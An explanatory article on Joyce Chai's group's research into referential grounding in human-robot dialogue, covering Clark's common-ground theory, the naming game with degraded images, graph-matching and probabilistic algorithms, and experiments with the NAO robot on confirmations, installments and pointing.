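# Joyce Chai's research on common ground in human-robot dialogue

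## The problem of mismatched perception, and how people deal with it

Human-robot dialogue is a field of computer science that studies how people and robots can talk about the things around them. Much of that talk depends on referential grounding, which means reaching a mutual understanding of which object an expression refers to. Two people at the same table rarely have to think about this, but it often takes deliberate effort between a person and a robot because the robot's software may fail to recognise things that the person picks out at a glance.

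Chai, Fang and colleagues (2016) give a simple example in *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*. A person refers to "the blue cup next to the panda", but the robot has detected only a small bluish object beside a big one, so nothing in its record of the scene corresponds to "cup" or "panda". The person will also have trouble identifying the cup if the robot describes it in its own terms, as a small white-blue object next to a big object.

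Joyce Chai is a computer scientist who led the Language and Interaction Research group at Michigan State University. She worked on this problem there between 2012 and 2016 with Changsong Liu, Rui Fang, Lanbo She and others. They call the person's and the robot's representations of a scene "misaligned" when their contents differ. "Perceptual mismatch", the difference between what the person and the robot can recognise in the same scene, is a less ambiguous name, because "AI alignment" refers to the unrelated effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. To find out how people cope with this mismatch, the group first turned to a theory from psychology.

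### Clark's account of common ground

The theory comes from Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, and several co-authors. Its central idea is common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that two partners share and believe they share. If two colleagues separately hear that a meeting is off, the news is not yet common ground. Neither knows that the other has heard it, so neither can rely on it when they talk. Grounding is how partners in a conversation establish that one has understood what the other meant.

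Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, contrast this account with what they call the literary model of reference, in which a speaker, like a writer with a distant reader, only has to utter a phrase that singles out the thing. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, found a similar assumption in most theories of conversation, which treat the content of a sentence as entering common ground more or less automatically once someone utters it. In their counterexample, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may mishear this as "She's sleeping", or he may think that Ann means Diane or that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann's and Bob's beliefs about what they have established then differ, and later remarks can make them diverge further.

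In Clark and Schaefer's account, people prevent this in two phases. In the presentation phase, one person presents an utterance to the other. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, perhaps after a "pardon?" and a repetition. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, list the most common kinds of evidence as acknowledgements ("uh huh"), a relevant next turn and continued attention. They hold that people look for these positive signs and do not just wait for complaints. Understanding only has to be good enough "for current purposes". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who simply carries on may have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand.

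A speaker can also split a presentation into installments, parts of a description that the listener confirms one at a time before the speaker goes on. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, an expert is telling a novice how to assemble a pump. The expert mentions the spout, adds that it is the little one that looks like the end of an oil can, and waits for an "okay" before saying where to put it.

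Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this seemingly laborious process by a principle of least collaborative effort. Speakers and listeners try to minimise the work they do jointly, from the first attempt at a reference to its acceptance. It can therefore take less joint effort to offer a description one knows to be poor and let the partner improve it. Speakers do this when they are short of time, when the full description would be too much to take in at once, or when they cannot tell what the partner would accept. The last reason applies to a person who does not know which words correspond to anything the robot can recognise.

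The main evidence in the 1986 paper is an experiment with eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the students in each pair, and both had the same 12 cards showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game Tangram. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to lay out the cards in a given order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating", with two arms sticking out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". Practice alone would not explain the shortening, since Krauss and Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that people shorten their descriptions this way only if the listener can talk back.

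But these students had identical cards and knew it, so they could disagree only about how to describe a figure. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) report that the theory also held up in a test with partners who had different goals, though this is not a difference in what they could see. In his doctoral dissertation under Chai, *Referential Grounding Towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue*, Liu (2015) notes that earlier experiments had left out partners with mismatched perception, and that the theory's implications for them were unclear.

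According to Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, most AI researchers working on dialogue had assumed that information becomes common ground by itself when the partners are together. Clark disagreed, even for two people. In a passage from his 1996 book that Chai and colleagues quote, he gives each person a "perceptual shell", the part of the world that he or she can perceive at a given moment. The shells of two people overlap when they are together, but they still have to attend to the same things and become confident that they have done so. Chai and colleagues argue that a human and a robot lack even this overlap. The cup stands in front of both partners, but only the human recognises it as a cup. In Liu's version of the scene, the robot takes the blue cup for a can and registers the black toy panda as white, so describing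 an object by its colour may fail as badly as naming it.

Traum also objects that Clark and Schaefer's model is hard to implement in a machine. If someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning", a listener relying on the model can't tell at that point whether the presentation is complete or whether "and load it with oranges" will follow. Chai's group adopted the general idea of presentation and acceptance, and looked for the particular forms it takes when two partners see a scene differently.

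### The naming game

In *Towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue*, Liu, Fang and Chai (2012) studied mismatched perception by pairing two people and degrading the picture that one of them saw. They explain that people whose perception truly differs are hard to recruit, and that the difference is hard to measure or control. The usual alternative in robotics is a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden human operator runs the robot. But the operator needs a principle for deciding what the robot should say when it cannot identify an object, and nobody knew what that principle should be. Liu traces the two-person design to "ablated human capability" studies, in which researchers restrict a person's abilities until they resemble a machine's and watch how the person copes. Earlier studies of this kind dealt with errors in speech recognition.

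The game keeps Clark's roles of director and matcher. The director saw an original image, in which a program had placed pictures of everyday things, such as fruit and office supplies, at random on a background. The matcher saw a version produced by standard computer vision software, which separated the objects from the background, measured the colour and shape of each, and searched a store of known objects for the one with the most similar shape. If the software took an object for a pear, the matcher saw a stock illustration of a pear in the original object's average colour, at its position and with its height and width. The matcher therefore usually saw the wrong kind of object, but mostly in the right place.

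Some objects had secret names, shown only on the director's screen, and the director had to tell the matcher which object had which name. When the matcher felt sure which object a name belonged to, they clicked on the object and repeated the name aloud. The task was complete once the matcher had recorded a name for every target, whether or not the names were correct. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the names were correct, whereas Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs reported an error rate of 2%. The recordings are therefore better evidence of how people try to repair a mismatch than of how well they succeed.

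Three pairs played the game on eight images each, which gave 24 dialogues and 177 named objects. The matcher's picture represented 9 of these objects correctly (5.1%). The software had misrecognised 150 (84.7%), and the remaining 18 (10.2%) were missing or merged with a neighbour. Liu and colleagues attributed the high error rate to their simple algorithms, so the figures apply to this game and not to robots in general. Later papers from the group use 32 and 62 dialogues.

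### A yellow pepper named Brittany

Several of the group's publications include the same exchange, which first appeared in *Modeling Collaborative Referring for Situated Referential Grounding* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2013). The director wants to name a yellow pepper but first describes "a cluster of four objects in the upper left" and asks whether the matcher sees it. The matcher does. This installment is well chosen because the matcher can find four objects close together without recognising any of them.

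The director moves on to a blue cup at the corner of the cluster. The matcher sees a square there and says so, adding "but fine, it is blue". (In the 2016 article the reply opens with "not a cup", which makes it more of a rejection.) Position and colour agree, so the director decides to "just go with that" and moves to the object right under it, a yellow pepper. The matcher sees an apple there, though an "orangish yellow" one. The director then says that the pepper's name is Brittany.

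The matcher could have clicked on the apple, but instead asks, "the bottom left of those four?", and explains that there is a yellow pepper in the upper right. The director checks that the matcher means the upper right of the four, the object to the right of the blue cup. The director then says that this object is actually a green apple, perhaps with some yellow on it, and that its name is Ashley. So the software had turned the pepper into an apple and the apple beside the cup into a yellow pepper. A matcher who relied only on the words "yellow pepper" would have given the name Brittany to the apple called Ashley.

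The director settles the question about the bottom left by accounting for the other pepper rather than giving a plain yes, which also supplies the next name. By then both players also accept "the blue cup" as a landmark. One of them has never seen a cup there, but the phrase works because they have agreed on the location it refers to.

The matcher does much more than say "ok". In another dialogue from the 2012 paper, the director proposes starting in the top right, and the matcher immediately reports two rows of items there, all "circular or apple shaped", and later asks whether one row has only three. Liu and colleagues call the most common form of such help agent-present-human-accept. The matcher, who stands in for the robot, says what it sees, and the director builds the next description on it. In their tidied-up example, the director mentions a kiwi fruit, but the matcher can find only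 an apple. The director accepts the apple as a reference point by asking whether there is a mug to its right. When the matcher says yes, the director explains that the kiwi is to the apple's left.

In the 32 dialogues of the 2013 paper, matchers mentioned 307 objects, counting each object once per dialogue. Of these, 187 (61%) were objects that the matcher presented first and the director then took up. The same 187 make up nearly half of the 384 objects that directors mentioned. In nine dialogues, fewer than 30% of the director's objects came from the matcher, while in twelve, more than 60% did. Directors in those twelve specified fewer properties and relations, averaging 12 and 8 per dialogue, against 20 and 11 in the nine. This is roughly what one would expect from least collaborative effort, with one partner describing less as the other describes more. It could equally reflect the habits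 of particular pairs or the difficulty of particular images.

The obvious weakness is the small number of players. Three pairs produced the first 24 dialogues, so a single talkative matcher would affect a third of the data, and Liu records that all the participants were students at Michigan State. The dialogues show that people can use these repairs and that some use them heavily, but they don't establish whether 61% is a typical share.

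They also don't show how people would treat a robot, since each director was talking to another person. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) describes conversations of the kind Chai's group had avoided, between a human commander and a robot with a hidden operator. The commander relies on photographs that the robot sends. Once the robot has moved, the last photograph no longer matches what is in front of it, so the commander asks for a new one to restore common ground. Players of the naming game relied on descriptions instead, so the repairs people choose probably depend on what the partner and the medium allow.

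The matcher was also a person, able to reason about the flaws in the robot's view of the scene. A student who sees a blue square where the director reports a cup can guess that the picture is wrong and decide that the colour is enough to identify the object. A robot needs a procedure for making that judgement, one that tolerates a wrong label when colour and position fit. Chai's group looked for one in algorithms that match a network of the objects people mention to a network of the objects the robot detects.

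## Algorithms for working out what the person means, tested on recorded dialogues

Chai's group turned the kind of judgement the matcher made about the blue square into a calculation. Their software scores how well each of the director's descriptions fits each object the robot has detected. It then looks for the set of pairings that fits best overall, even if no single description fits perfectly.

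### Matching two graphs

The software builds two networks. The dialogue graph has a node for each object the speakers have mentioned, which stores their words for it, such as "yellow" and "pepper". A link between two nodes stores a relation such as "right under". The vision graph has a node for each object the robot has detected, which stores measurements of its size, its position in pixels, and its colour as amounts of red, green and blue. To work out what the director means, the software must match each node of the dialogue graph to the correct node of the vision graph.

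There is no direct way to compare a word with a number of pixels, so the group wrote a symbol grounding function for each word. The function takes a measurement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits. In their 2012 paper, Liu and colleagues give the function for "top" as an example. Their images are 800 pixels high, and y is the distance from the top edge to the centre of the object:

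f = 1 − y/800 if y is below 400, and f = 0 otherwise.

An object 200 pixels down therefore scores 0.75. The software turns each score into a cost by taking its negative logarithm, and adds up the costs of all the properties, such as type, colour and location:

cost of mapping a described object to a detected one = Σ −ln f(word, feature).

A score of 1 has a cost of 0, and a score of 0.75 has a cost of 0.29. An object just above the middle of the picture scores about 0.5, which gives a cost of about 0.69. An object in the lower half scores 0, and its cost is high enough to rule it out. The cost of a relation has the same form but depends on the measurements of two objects.

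The best mapping has the lowest total penalty. Computer scientists call the method inexact graph matching because the mapping does not have to be perfect. The director's yellow pepper can map to an object that the software has labelled an apple if its colour and neighbours fit well enough. A described object can also map to nothing, for a fixed penalty. This is the right result when the software has failed to detect the object, and a robot could respond by asking a question.

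Trying every mapping is impractical. If a director describes 12 objects in a scene of 13, there are about 6.2 billion ways to pair each description with a different object. The group instead used a beam search, which adds one described object at a time and keeps only a limited number of the best-scoring partial mappings at each step. This search can discard the correct mapping before it reaches the evidence that would have favoured it.

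Liu and colleagues tested the method on 24 dialogues from the naming game, with and without the relations between objects. Including relations raised accuracy from 38.7% to 66% on the 150 misrecognised objects, and from 39.5% to 64.4% on all 177 named objects. Because the detected positions were mostly right, a phrase like "to the left of the apple" could still help when the word "kiwi" did not. For the 18 objects that were missing or merged with a neighbour, the test was whether the algorithm detected the problem. It did for 8 with relations and 6 without, too small a difference to mean much.

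### Objects the robot has already named

The 2012 test left out everything the matcher said. In their 2013 paper, Liu and colleagues included the matcher's speech by using the agent-present-human-accept pattern. They explain the idea with the conversation about the kiwi, the apple and the mug.

Suppose the robot has detected an apple, a mug and something it cannot identify, which is really the kiwi. When the director mentions a kiwi, the software adds a node for it but finds no good match. The robot replies that it sees an apple. The software adds a node for this apple too, but doesn't need to match it, because the robot was already describing a particular object in its own vision graph. The director then asks about a mug to the right of "that apple". The phrases "an apple" and "that apple" refer to the same thing, a relation called coreference, so the software links the director's phrase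 to the same object and only has to find the mug. Once the director adds that the kiwi is to the left of the apple, the software can match it to the unidentified object there.

Chai and colleagues call these ready-made connections "must-links". The search starts from them and excludes any mapping that contradicts them. If 6 of the 12 objects in the earlier calculation already have such links, the number of possible mappings falls from 6.2 billion to 5,040.

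The 2013 paper also handles phrases that refer to groups of objects. A link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, so it can represent "to the right of the blue cup" but not "the upper right of the four of them". A link in a hypergraph can join two sets of nodes. For the second phrase, one set contains the green apple and the other contains all four objects in the cluster.

Liu and colleagues tested both additions on 32 dialogues, with these average accuracies:

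| | Ordinary graph | Hypergraph |
|---|---|---|
| Without the robot's own descriptions | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| With the robot's own descriptions | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Liu's dissertation adds a baseline of 31.4% for matching by properties alone. Hypergraphs helped by only about 4 percentage points without the robot's descriptions but by more than 10 with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that in a hypergraph, one known object makes all the others in its group easier to place, whereas in an ordinary graph it helps only one neighbour per link.

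The gain of 18.3 points may not come entirely from better matching. Liu and colleagues had marked by hand which of the directors' objects the matcher had mentioned first. If the score counted these as correct answers, accuracy would rise even if the algorithm matched no better. The dissertation does not fully settle this, but it explains that the algorithm matches only "the remaining ungrounded nodes" when it has the links, and all the nodes when it does not.

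The score appears to leave out the linked objects. In the twelve dialogues where more than 60% of the director's objects had links, accuracy was 63.6%. If the score had counted all the linked objects as correct, the algorithm would have matched fewer than one in ten of the others, yet it scored 45.3% on the same dialogues without using any links. So the gain probably does reflect better matching of the remaining objects. But the score without links seems to cover all the directors' objects. If so, the two scores cover different sets, and the objects that directors introduced themselves may be easier or harder to match than the ones matchers volunteered.

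More description from the robot did not always help more. The links raised accuracy by 7.3 points in the dialogues with the fewest links, 27.2 points in the middle group, and 18.3 points in the dialogues with the most. The directors gave sparser descriptions in this last group, and Liu and colleagues think these were sometimes too thin to identify an object even with the robot's help.

### Ranked guesses and automatic language processing

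The beam search often gave only one candidate for an object, which is little use to a robot that needs to ask which of two objects the person means. It also took more than a minute once the dialogue graph had over 15 nodes. Liu, She and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Labeling for Efficient Referential Grounding based on Collaborative Discourse*, replaced it with a method that calculates how likely each described object is to match each detected object.

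The algorithm sets the initial probabilities from properties alone, then repeatedly updates them using the relations between each object and its neighbours. In an invented example, a person mentions a cup to the left of a box. Going by properties, objects A and B are equally likely to be the cup, while the box is object C with probability 0.9 and object D with probability 0.1. The relation "left of" scores 0.8 for A and C, 0.2 for B and C, and 0.5 for either A or B with D. The support for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the support for B is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. The algorithm multiplies each support by the initial probability of 0.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes A the cup with probability 0.77. It also uses the cup's probabilities to update the box's, and repeats the process until the probabilities settle. Liu reports that this often takes five rounds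 or fewer, and that the whole calculation takes about a second at most.

Probabilistic labeling can also account for uncertainty about coreference. It keeps the nodes for "that" and the apple separate and treats their coreference as one more uncertain relation. The beam search merges the two nodes before it starts, so whether "that" means the apple has to be decided first.

This time the group used software to process the language as well. One program extracted properties and relations from the director's words, and another judged which expressions corefer. The test covered 62 dialogues, with an average of 13 objects per image. The table shows how often the correct object was the first guess, or among the first two or three:

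| | First guess | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.7% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Older search | 19.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| Probabilistic labeling | 24.9% | 36.1% | 45.0% |
| Probabilistic labeling with hand-annotated coreference | 66.4% | 74.8% | 81.9% |

With three guesses, the older search did slightly worse than chance because it produced no alternatives for many of the objects. The new algorithm did better, but correct coreference made the biggest difference in the table, adding 41.5 points to the accuracy of the first guess, compared with 5.8 for the change of algorithm. The automatic coreference program found 43% of the true links, and 26% of the links it proposed were wrong.

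Coreference is unusually hard to resolve in these conversations. In written English, "an apple" normally introduces something new, and later mentions say "the apple". Liu gives an example in which a director says "an apple" five times while describing only two apples and a pear. A program using only the words is unlikely to work out which mentions refer to the same object, so Liu proposes solving coreference and object matching jointly, using information from the scene.

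The 2012 and 2013 accuracies of around 65% also relied on people to write out what the director's utterances meant and which expressions referred to the same thing. They show that a robot can make up for very poor object recognition if it understands the language almost perfectly. When the language was processed automatically in the later test, the older search was right about one time in five. That test used more dialogues and counted objects differently, so the drop does not show exactly how much accuracy was lost to automation, but a working robot would have been much closer to the lower figure.

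### Learning which perceptions to rely on

The earlier software treated type, colour and position as equally reliable, although a robot may be good at recognising colours and bad at recognising cans. In *Learning to Mediate Perceptual Differences in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Liu and Chai (2015) gave each property a weight between 0 and 1 and had the software learn the weights from conversations. Here a mapping has a score instead of a cost. The score of a pairing is the average of weight × f(word, feature) over its properties. Relations contribute in the same way, and the software chooses the mapping with the highest total.

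All the weights start at 1. After each training dialogue, the software compares its best guesses with the correct mapping. If its first guess was wrong, it looks for weights that give the correct mapping the highest possible score, with a penalty for each wrong guess that still scores higher. Because the total score is a weighted sum, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The software then moves the old weights halfway towards the new ones, so one odd conversation cannot change them completely.

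Liu and Chai tested this on 147 dialogues from one of the group's experiments with NAO, a small humanoid robot. In the "high-mismatch" half of the data, the experimenters had made the robot misrecognise 60% or 90% of the objects. After 20 training dialogues from this half, the weights averaged 0.45 for type, 0.90 for colour and 0.71 for spatial relation. Liu's dissertation calls spatial relation "location", meaning where an object is in the robot's view, as in "the object in the front". Its lower weight may be due to vague wording, since several objects can be "in the front". In the low-mismatch half, where the robot misrecognised 10% or 30% of the objects, all three weights stayed above 0.85.

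In an invented example, a person asks for "the blue can". Object A is blue but does not look like a can to the robot, so it scores 0.1 on type and 0.9 on colour. Object B looks like a can but is hardly blue, so it scores 0.9 on type and 0.2 on colour. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.50. With the learned weights of 0.45 for type and 0.90 for colour, A scores higher, because A gets (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.43 and B gets (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.29.

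On high-mismatch dialogues that the software had not trained on, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 53.8% within five training dialogues and then levelled off. Accuracy did not change on low-mismatch dialogues, where there was little to correct.

Liu and Chai also tried giving each word its own weight. They shifted all the objects in the low-mismatch data 300 pixels to the left in the robot's view and distorted the colours. The weight for "left" fell from 0.95 to 0.19, and the weight for "orange" from 0.92 to 0.47. Low weights can show which grounding functions need repair. When the software revised the functions for "left", "orange" and "pink" after five dialogues, accuracy on the distorted scenes rose from 48.7% to 58.7%. Liu suggests that a robot could keep separate weights for each person, so that it would rely less on the colour words of someone who confuses red and green.

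The method lowers a word's weight when the word fits the wrong objects, but not when it fails to fit the right ones. In the distorted scenes, the robot tended to see blue objects as pink. The weight for "pink" fell because the word now fitted the wrong objects, but the weight for "blue" stayed at 0.97 even though the robot was failing to recognise blue objects.

Two assumptions also make the test easier than real use. First, the errors were simulated, with wrong labels assigned at random to the misrecognised objects, whereas a real camera in poor light might keep making the same mistake. Second, the software received the correct mapping after every training dialogue, which Liu and Chai call a strong assumption. They expect a robot to get this information by checking with the person, but some of the original conversations ended with the robot having matched an object wrongly or not at all.

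### The limits of overhearing

In all these tests the software worked from a recording, so it could not ask about unclear descriptions. People also do worse when they cannot ask questions. In a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, listeners who took part in a matching game were almost always right, while people who heard every word but could not speak got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth.

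Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave a similar task to seven vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models read transcripts of people matching photographs of dogs or baskets, and had to pick out the same pictures from a set of 13. The large commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 45.8% and 76.5%, depending on the model and the round, while the human matchers had scored 100%. The models did not consistently improve over four rounds with the same pair of speakers, even though they could reread the earlier conversations. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. The task was easier than the naming game in one respect, because nobody had degraded the pictures.

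*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested vision-language models on recorded conversations between people whose maps differed, and found that some models overestimated how much common ground the two people had established. Models can also struggle when they take part in the conversation themselves. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) paired people and models as directors and matchers in a live game, and found that the models could not produce and interpret descriptions interactively in a way that kept communication smooth.

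## Experiments with live participants

A robot in a live conversation can tell the person what it has understood, which software working from a recording cannot do. In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, She and colleagues (2014) tested how much of its understanding the robot should share. They moved the naming game to a real table and gave the matcher's role to NAO, the small humanoid robot, which used the group's graph matching to work out which object a person meant.

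### A terse robot and a descriptive one

The table held ten everyday objects. Each participant had a printed picture that showed secret names for six of them, and had to teach those names to the robot. The 24 participants, all from the Michigan State campus, each did this with four different scenes, for a total of 96 dialogues.

The researchers made 10% or 30% of the objects unrecognisable to the robot in the low-mismatch scenes, and 60% or 90% in the high-mismatch scenes. They also varied how the robot replied. After each description, the software calculated its confidence that it had found the right object. A terse version of the robot said "Got it" if its confidence was at least 80%, asked whether it had the right object if its confidence was between 25% and 80%, and otherwise said "I don't see it". A descriptive version used the same thresholds to accept or reject an object but added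 what it saw, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric" or "I don't see it, but I see an orange bottle there". This imitated the matchers in the earlier game, who often volunteered what was in their picture. Both versions pointed as well as spoke. Every participant worked with each version twice.

In one sample conversation, a person asks the descriptive robot whether it sees a blue can behind a car. The robot says it doesn't, but that it sees an unknown blue object there, and asks whether that is the can. The person says yes and tells the robot that the can is named Mary. The robot stores a name only after the person accepts the robot's confirmation.

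A dialogue could end in two ways. The participant could decide that the robot had learned all six names, which Chai and colleagues call perceived common ground. Otherwise, the researchers stopped the dialogue once the robot had gone three minutes without learning anything. True common ground was the number of names that the robot had actually attached to the right objects. To compare the two versions of the robot on this measure, Chai and colleagues used only the dialogues that participants thought complete:

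| | Terse, low mismatch | Descriptive, low mismatch | Terse, high mismatch | Descriptive, high mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues thought complete (of 24) | 17 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Average correct names in those dialogues (of 6) | 3.47 | 3.67 | 2.36 | 3.67 |

Participants were far more likely to think they had succeeded with the terse robot, but they were usually wrong about some of the names. In dialogues where participants believed that the robot knew all the names, it had 136 of 258 right, or 53%, calculated from the averages in the table. The terse robot under high mismatch did worst, with fewer than half the names right.

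Chai and colleagues think that people took "Got it" as a sign of understanding when it wasn't one. The robot's pointing did not make clear which object it meant, because the table was crowded and the gesture imprecise. For example, a person might say that the green cup is Bill, and the robot might give the name to an orange bottle beside it. The person cannot detect the mistake from "Got it", but can if the robot says that the orange bottle is Bill.

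In their 2016 overview, Chai and colleagues add that such false beliefs are more harmful than a failure to reach common ground. This is plausible, since someone who later asks the robot to fetch Bill would get the wrong object without warning. But the experiment ended when the teaching did, so it did not measure this harm.

### Does description expose false agreement?

If the robot's descriptions mainly work by exposing mistakes, the dialogues that participants still think complete should contain fewer mistakes. Under low mismatch, the number of dialogues thought complete fell from 17 to 6 when the robot gave descriptions, but the average number of correct names in them rose only from 3.47 to 3.67, so participants still overlooked more than two wrong names on average. The high-mismatch results fit the explanation better. However, the overall effect of description on correct names was marginal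 (p = 0.083), and each of the descriptive robot's averages comes from only six dialogues, which may have been the easiest ones.

The unfinished dialogues are hard to interpret too. Participants would have triggered the three-minute rule if they kept noticing and rejecting wrong guesses, but also if the robot had lost track of the conversation. There is some evidence that the descriptive robot did lose track. Its descriptions gave participants more information about its view, but they also made coreference harder to resolve, because "it" or "the can" could refer back to objects the robot had described as well as those the participant had mentioned. The software's accuracy fell from 74.2% with the terse robot to 60.5% with the descriptive one under high mismatch, and from 65.1% to 60.5% under low mismatch, though only the larger drop was significant.

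Chai and colleagues also had participants repeat the 53 unfinished tasks after a break, this time with a hidden person correcting the robot's language processing. The first round was not fully automatic either, because a researcher typed in what participants said. Participants thought 28 of the repeated tasks were complete. At least 11 of these were with the descriptive robot, since only 17 of the 53 tasks involved the terse one. Language errors had therefore probably caused some of the descriptive robot's unfinished dialogues, although participants had also had practice by the second round.

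The repeats also provide the best evidence that description helps. Under high mismatch, the robot learned an average of 4.50 names correctly when it described what it saw and 3.25 when it did not. Under low mismatch, it did slightly better without descriptions, learning 4.75 names against 4.36. This interaction between description and mismatch was significant (p = 0.010). Chai and colleagues conclude that a terse reply is good enough when the person and the robot recognise mostly the same things, but not when their perception differs greatly.

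This comparison has a selection problem because participants repeated only the tasks that had failed. Under high mismatch, 10 of the 24 tasks had failed with the terse robot and 18 with the descriptive one. The terse robot's 10 failed tasks may have been unusually hard, which would lower its average. But the same bias should have appeared under low mismatch, where only 7 of the terse robot's tasks had failed, and the terse robot had the higher average there.

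The small samples are a more serious problem. Chai and colleagues do not say how many dialogues the average of 3.25 represents, but it seems to be four, because no other number up to ten fits both that average and the reported standard deviation of 1.26. The significance tests also treat the dialogues as independent, even though the same person could contribute several.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people overestimate what a robot has understood, since this happened in all four conditions. It gives much weaker evidence that descriptions correct the problem. A better test would use accurate language processing from the start, count the correct names in every dialogue, and ask participants which object they think the robot has assigned to each name.

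### Describing an object the robot cannot recognise

A robot needs to describe an object so that a person can identify it, a task called referring expression generation. Most earlier programs looked for a minimal description, with just enough detail to distinguish the object from others. They also assumed that the speaker and listener had the same information about the scene.

In *Towards Situated Dialogue*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2013) examined what happens when that assumption is false. They used 48 scenes with about 13 objects each, and degraded them with the same kind of computer vision software as in the naming game. A program described each object from the degraded scene. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then tried to find the described object in the original scene. Three people judged each description, and the majority choice counted as the answer.

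The program described an object by adding properties and relations, starting with the one with the lowest penalty, until the description fitted only one object in the robot's view. Each penalty was one minus the score from a symbol grounding function, so if "red" scored 0.9 for an object, calling it red carried a penalty of 0.1. The most successful version also divided the penalties for spatial relations by three, which made the program favor them over less reliable details such as the type of object.

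In *Referring Expression Generation towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue*, a dissertation under Chai, Fang (2015) reports that people identified 84.2% of the objects when the researchers gave the program correct information about the scene, but only 45.2% when it relied on the robot's own perception. The vision software had misrecognised 60.3% of the objects. In one scene it took a stapler for a cup. A version of the program that could not describe groups called the stapler "a small cup", so people looking at the original scene could not have found it. The version that could describe groups called it "a gray object on the top within a cluster of four objects". Adding one more detail than the minimum raised accuracy from 45.2% to 51.5%, still far below the 84.2% reached with correct information.

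### Learning to describe in installments

The next approach was to lead the listener to the object in stages. In *Collaborative Models for Referring Expression Generation in Situated Dialogue*, Fang, Doering and Chai (2014) built two programs that do this. Their episodic model plans the whole description in advance and gives it without stopping. It might mention a red pepper, then the three objects below it, and finally the yellow one on the right. Their installment model gives one part of the description at a time and uses the listener's response to decide what to say next.

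The installment model was trained through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to rewards. Its state consisted of the object the listener was meant to find, the last landmark the listener had found, and the objects and descriptions it could still use. Each action specified what to describe next, which of its properties to mention, and how to relate it to the landmark. The listener then clicked on the object or group that seemed to fit, or said that none did. If the listener found the right one, it became the new landmark; otherwise, the program dropped that description and tried something else.

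Finding the final object earned 100 points, finding an intermediate one earned 10, and any other result lost 1. The program estimated the total future reward of each action as a weighted sum of 22 features, such as how confident the robot was in its description and whether it was describing a group. Suppose it estimates 40 for an action. The listener finds the right landmark, which earns 10 points, and the program estimates 60 for its next action. The first estimate should have been nearer 70, so the program raises the weights of the features that produced it. During training, it chose a random action 20% of the time to avoid settling too early on a poor strategy.

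Training took 1,860 sessions and 6,775 exchanges with people online. Features to do with groups received some of the highest weights, so the program had learned to do what the director did by starting with a cluster of four objects. On the 48 scenes from the earlier study, people identified 68.9% of the objects with the installment model and 53.6% with the episodic model. They identified 47.2% with the old single descriptions. (This is slightly above the earlier 45.2% because Fang and colleagues left out objects that the vision software had split into pieces.)

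Both the training and the listener's responses contributed to the gain. When Fang tested the trained model with every installment treated as understood, its accuracy fell to 56.9%, so using the responses raised accuracy by 12 points. In one example, the program begins with "a group of 2", but the listener sees no such group. It then tries "a group of 4", which the listener finds, and refers to the orange object below it. The episodic model also starts with the group of two, but it cannot detect that the listener doesn't see that group.

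### Pointing and gaze

In Fang, Doering and Chai's *Embodied Collaborative Referring Expression Generation in Situated Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), the installment model controlled a NAO robot that sat across a table from a person. The robot described one of ten objects, and the person had to work out which one it meant. A deliberately simple vision system had misrecognised or wrongly separated about 73% of the objects. The 24 participants played 576 games, 72 in each of eight conditions. The robot either pointed or did not, and it used the person's spoken answers, the person's gaze, both or neither:

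| Feedback the robot used | Correct without pointing | Correct with pointing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 79% |
| Spoken "yes" or "no" | 53% | 88% |
| Gaze | 40% | 72% |
| Gaze and spoken answer | 47% | 67% |

Pointing raised overall accuracy from 50% to 76%. It was optional, and the robot calculated how difficult each gesture would be as log₂(distance/size + 1), multiplying the distance by 1.5 if the object was part of a group. An object 10 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres away therefore scored 2 on its own and about 2.5 in a group. The robot pointed with 89% of its descriptions. The gesture probably helped because it depends on where an object is, and a robot may be able to locate an object it cannot identify. Fang and colleagues also noticed that pointing made it clearer whose left or right the robot referred to.

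Spoken answers did not help without pointing, even though feedback had helped a lot in the online study. One likely reason is that the online listeners clicked on an object, which showed the program what they had understood, while a "yes" at the table only showed that the person thought they had found something. The robot then used its own intended object as the next landmark, even if the person was looking at a different one.

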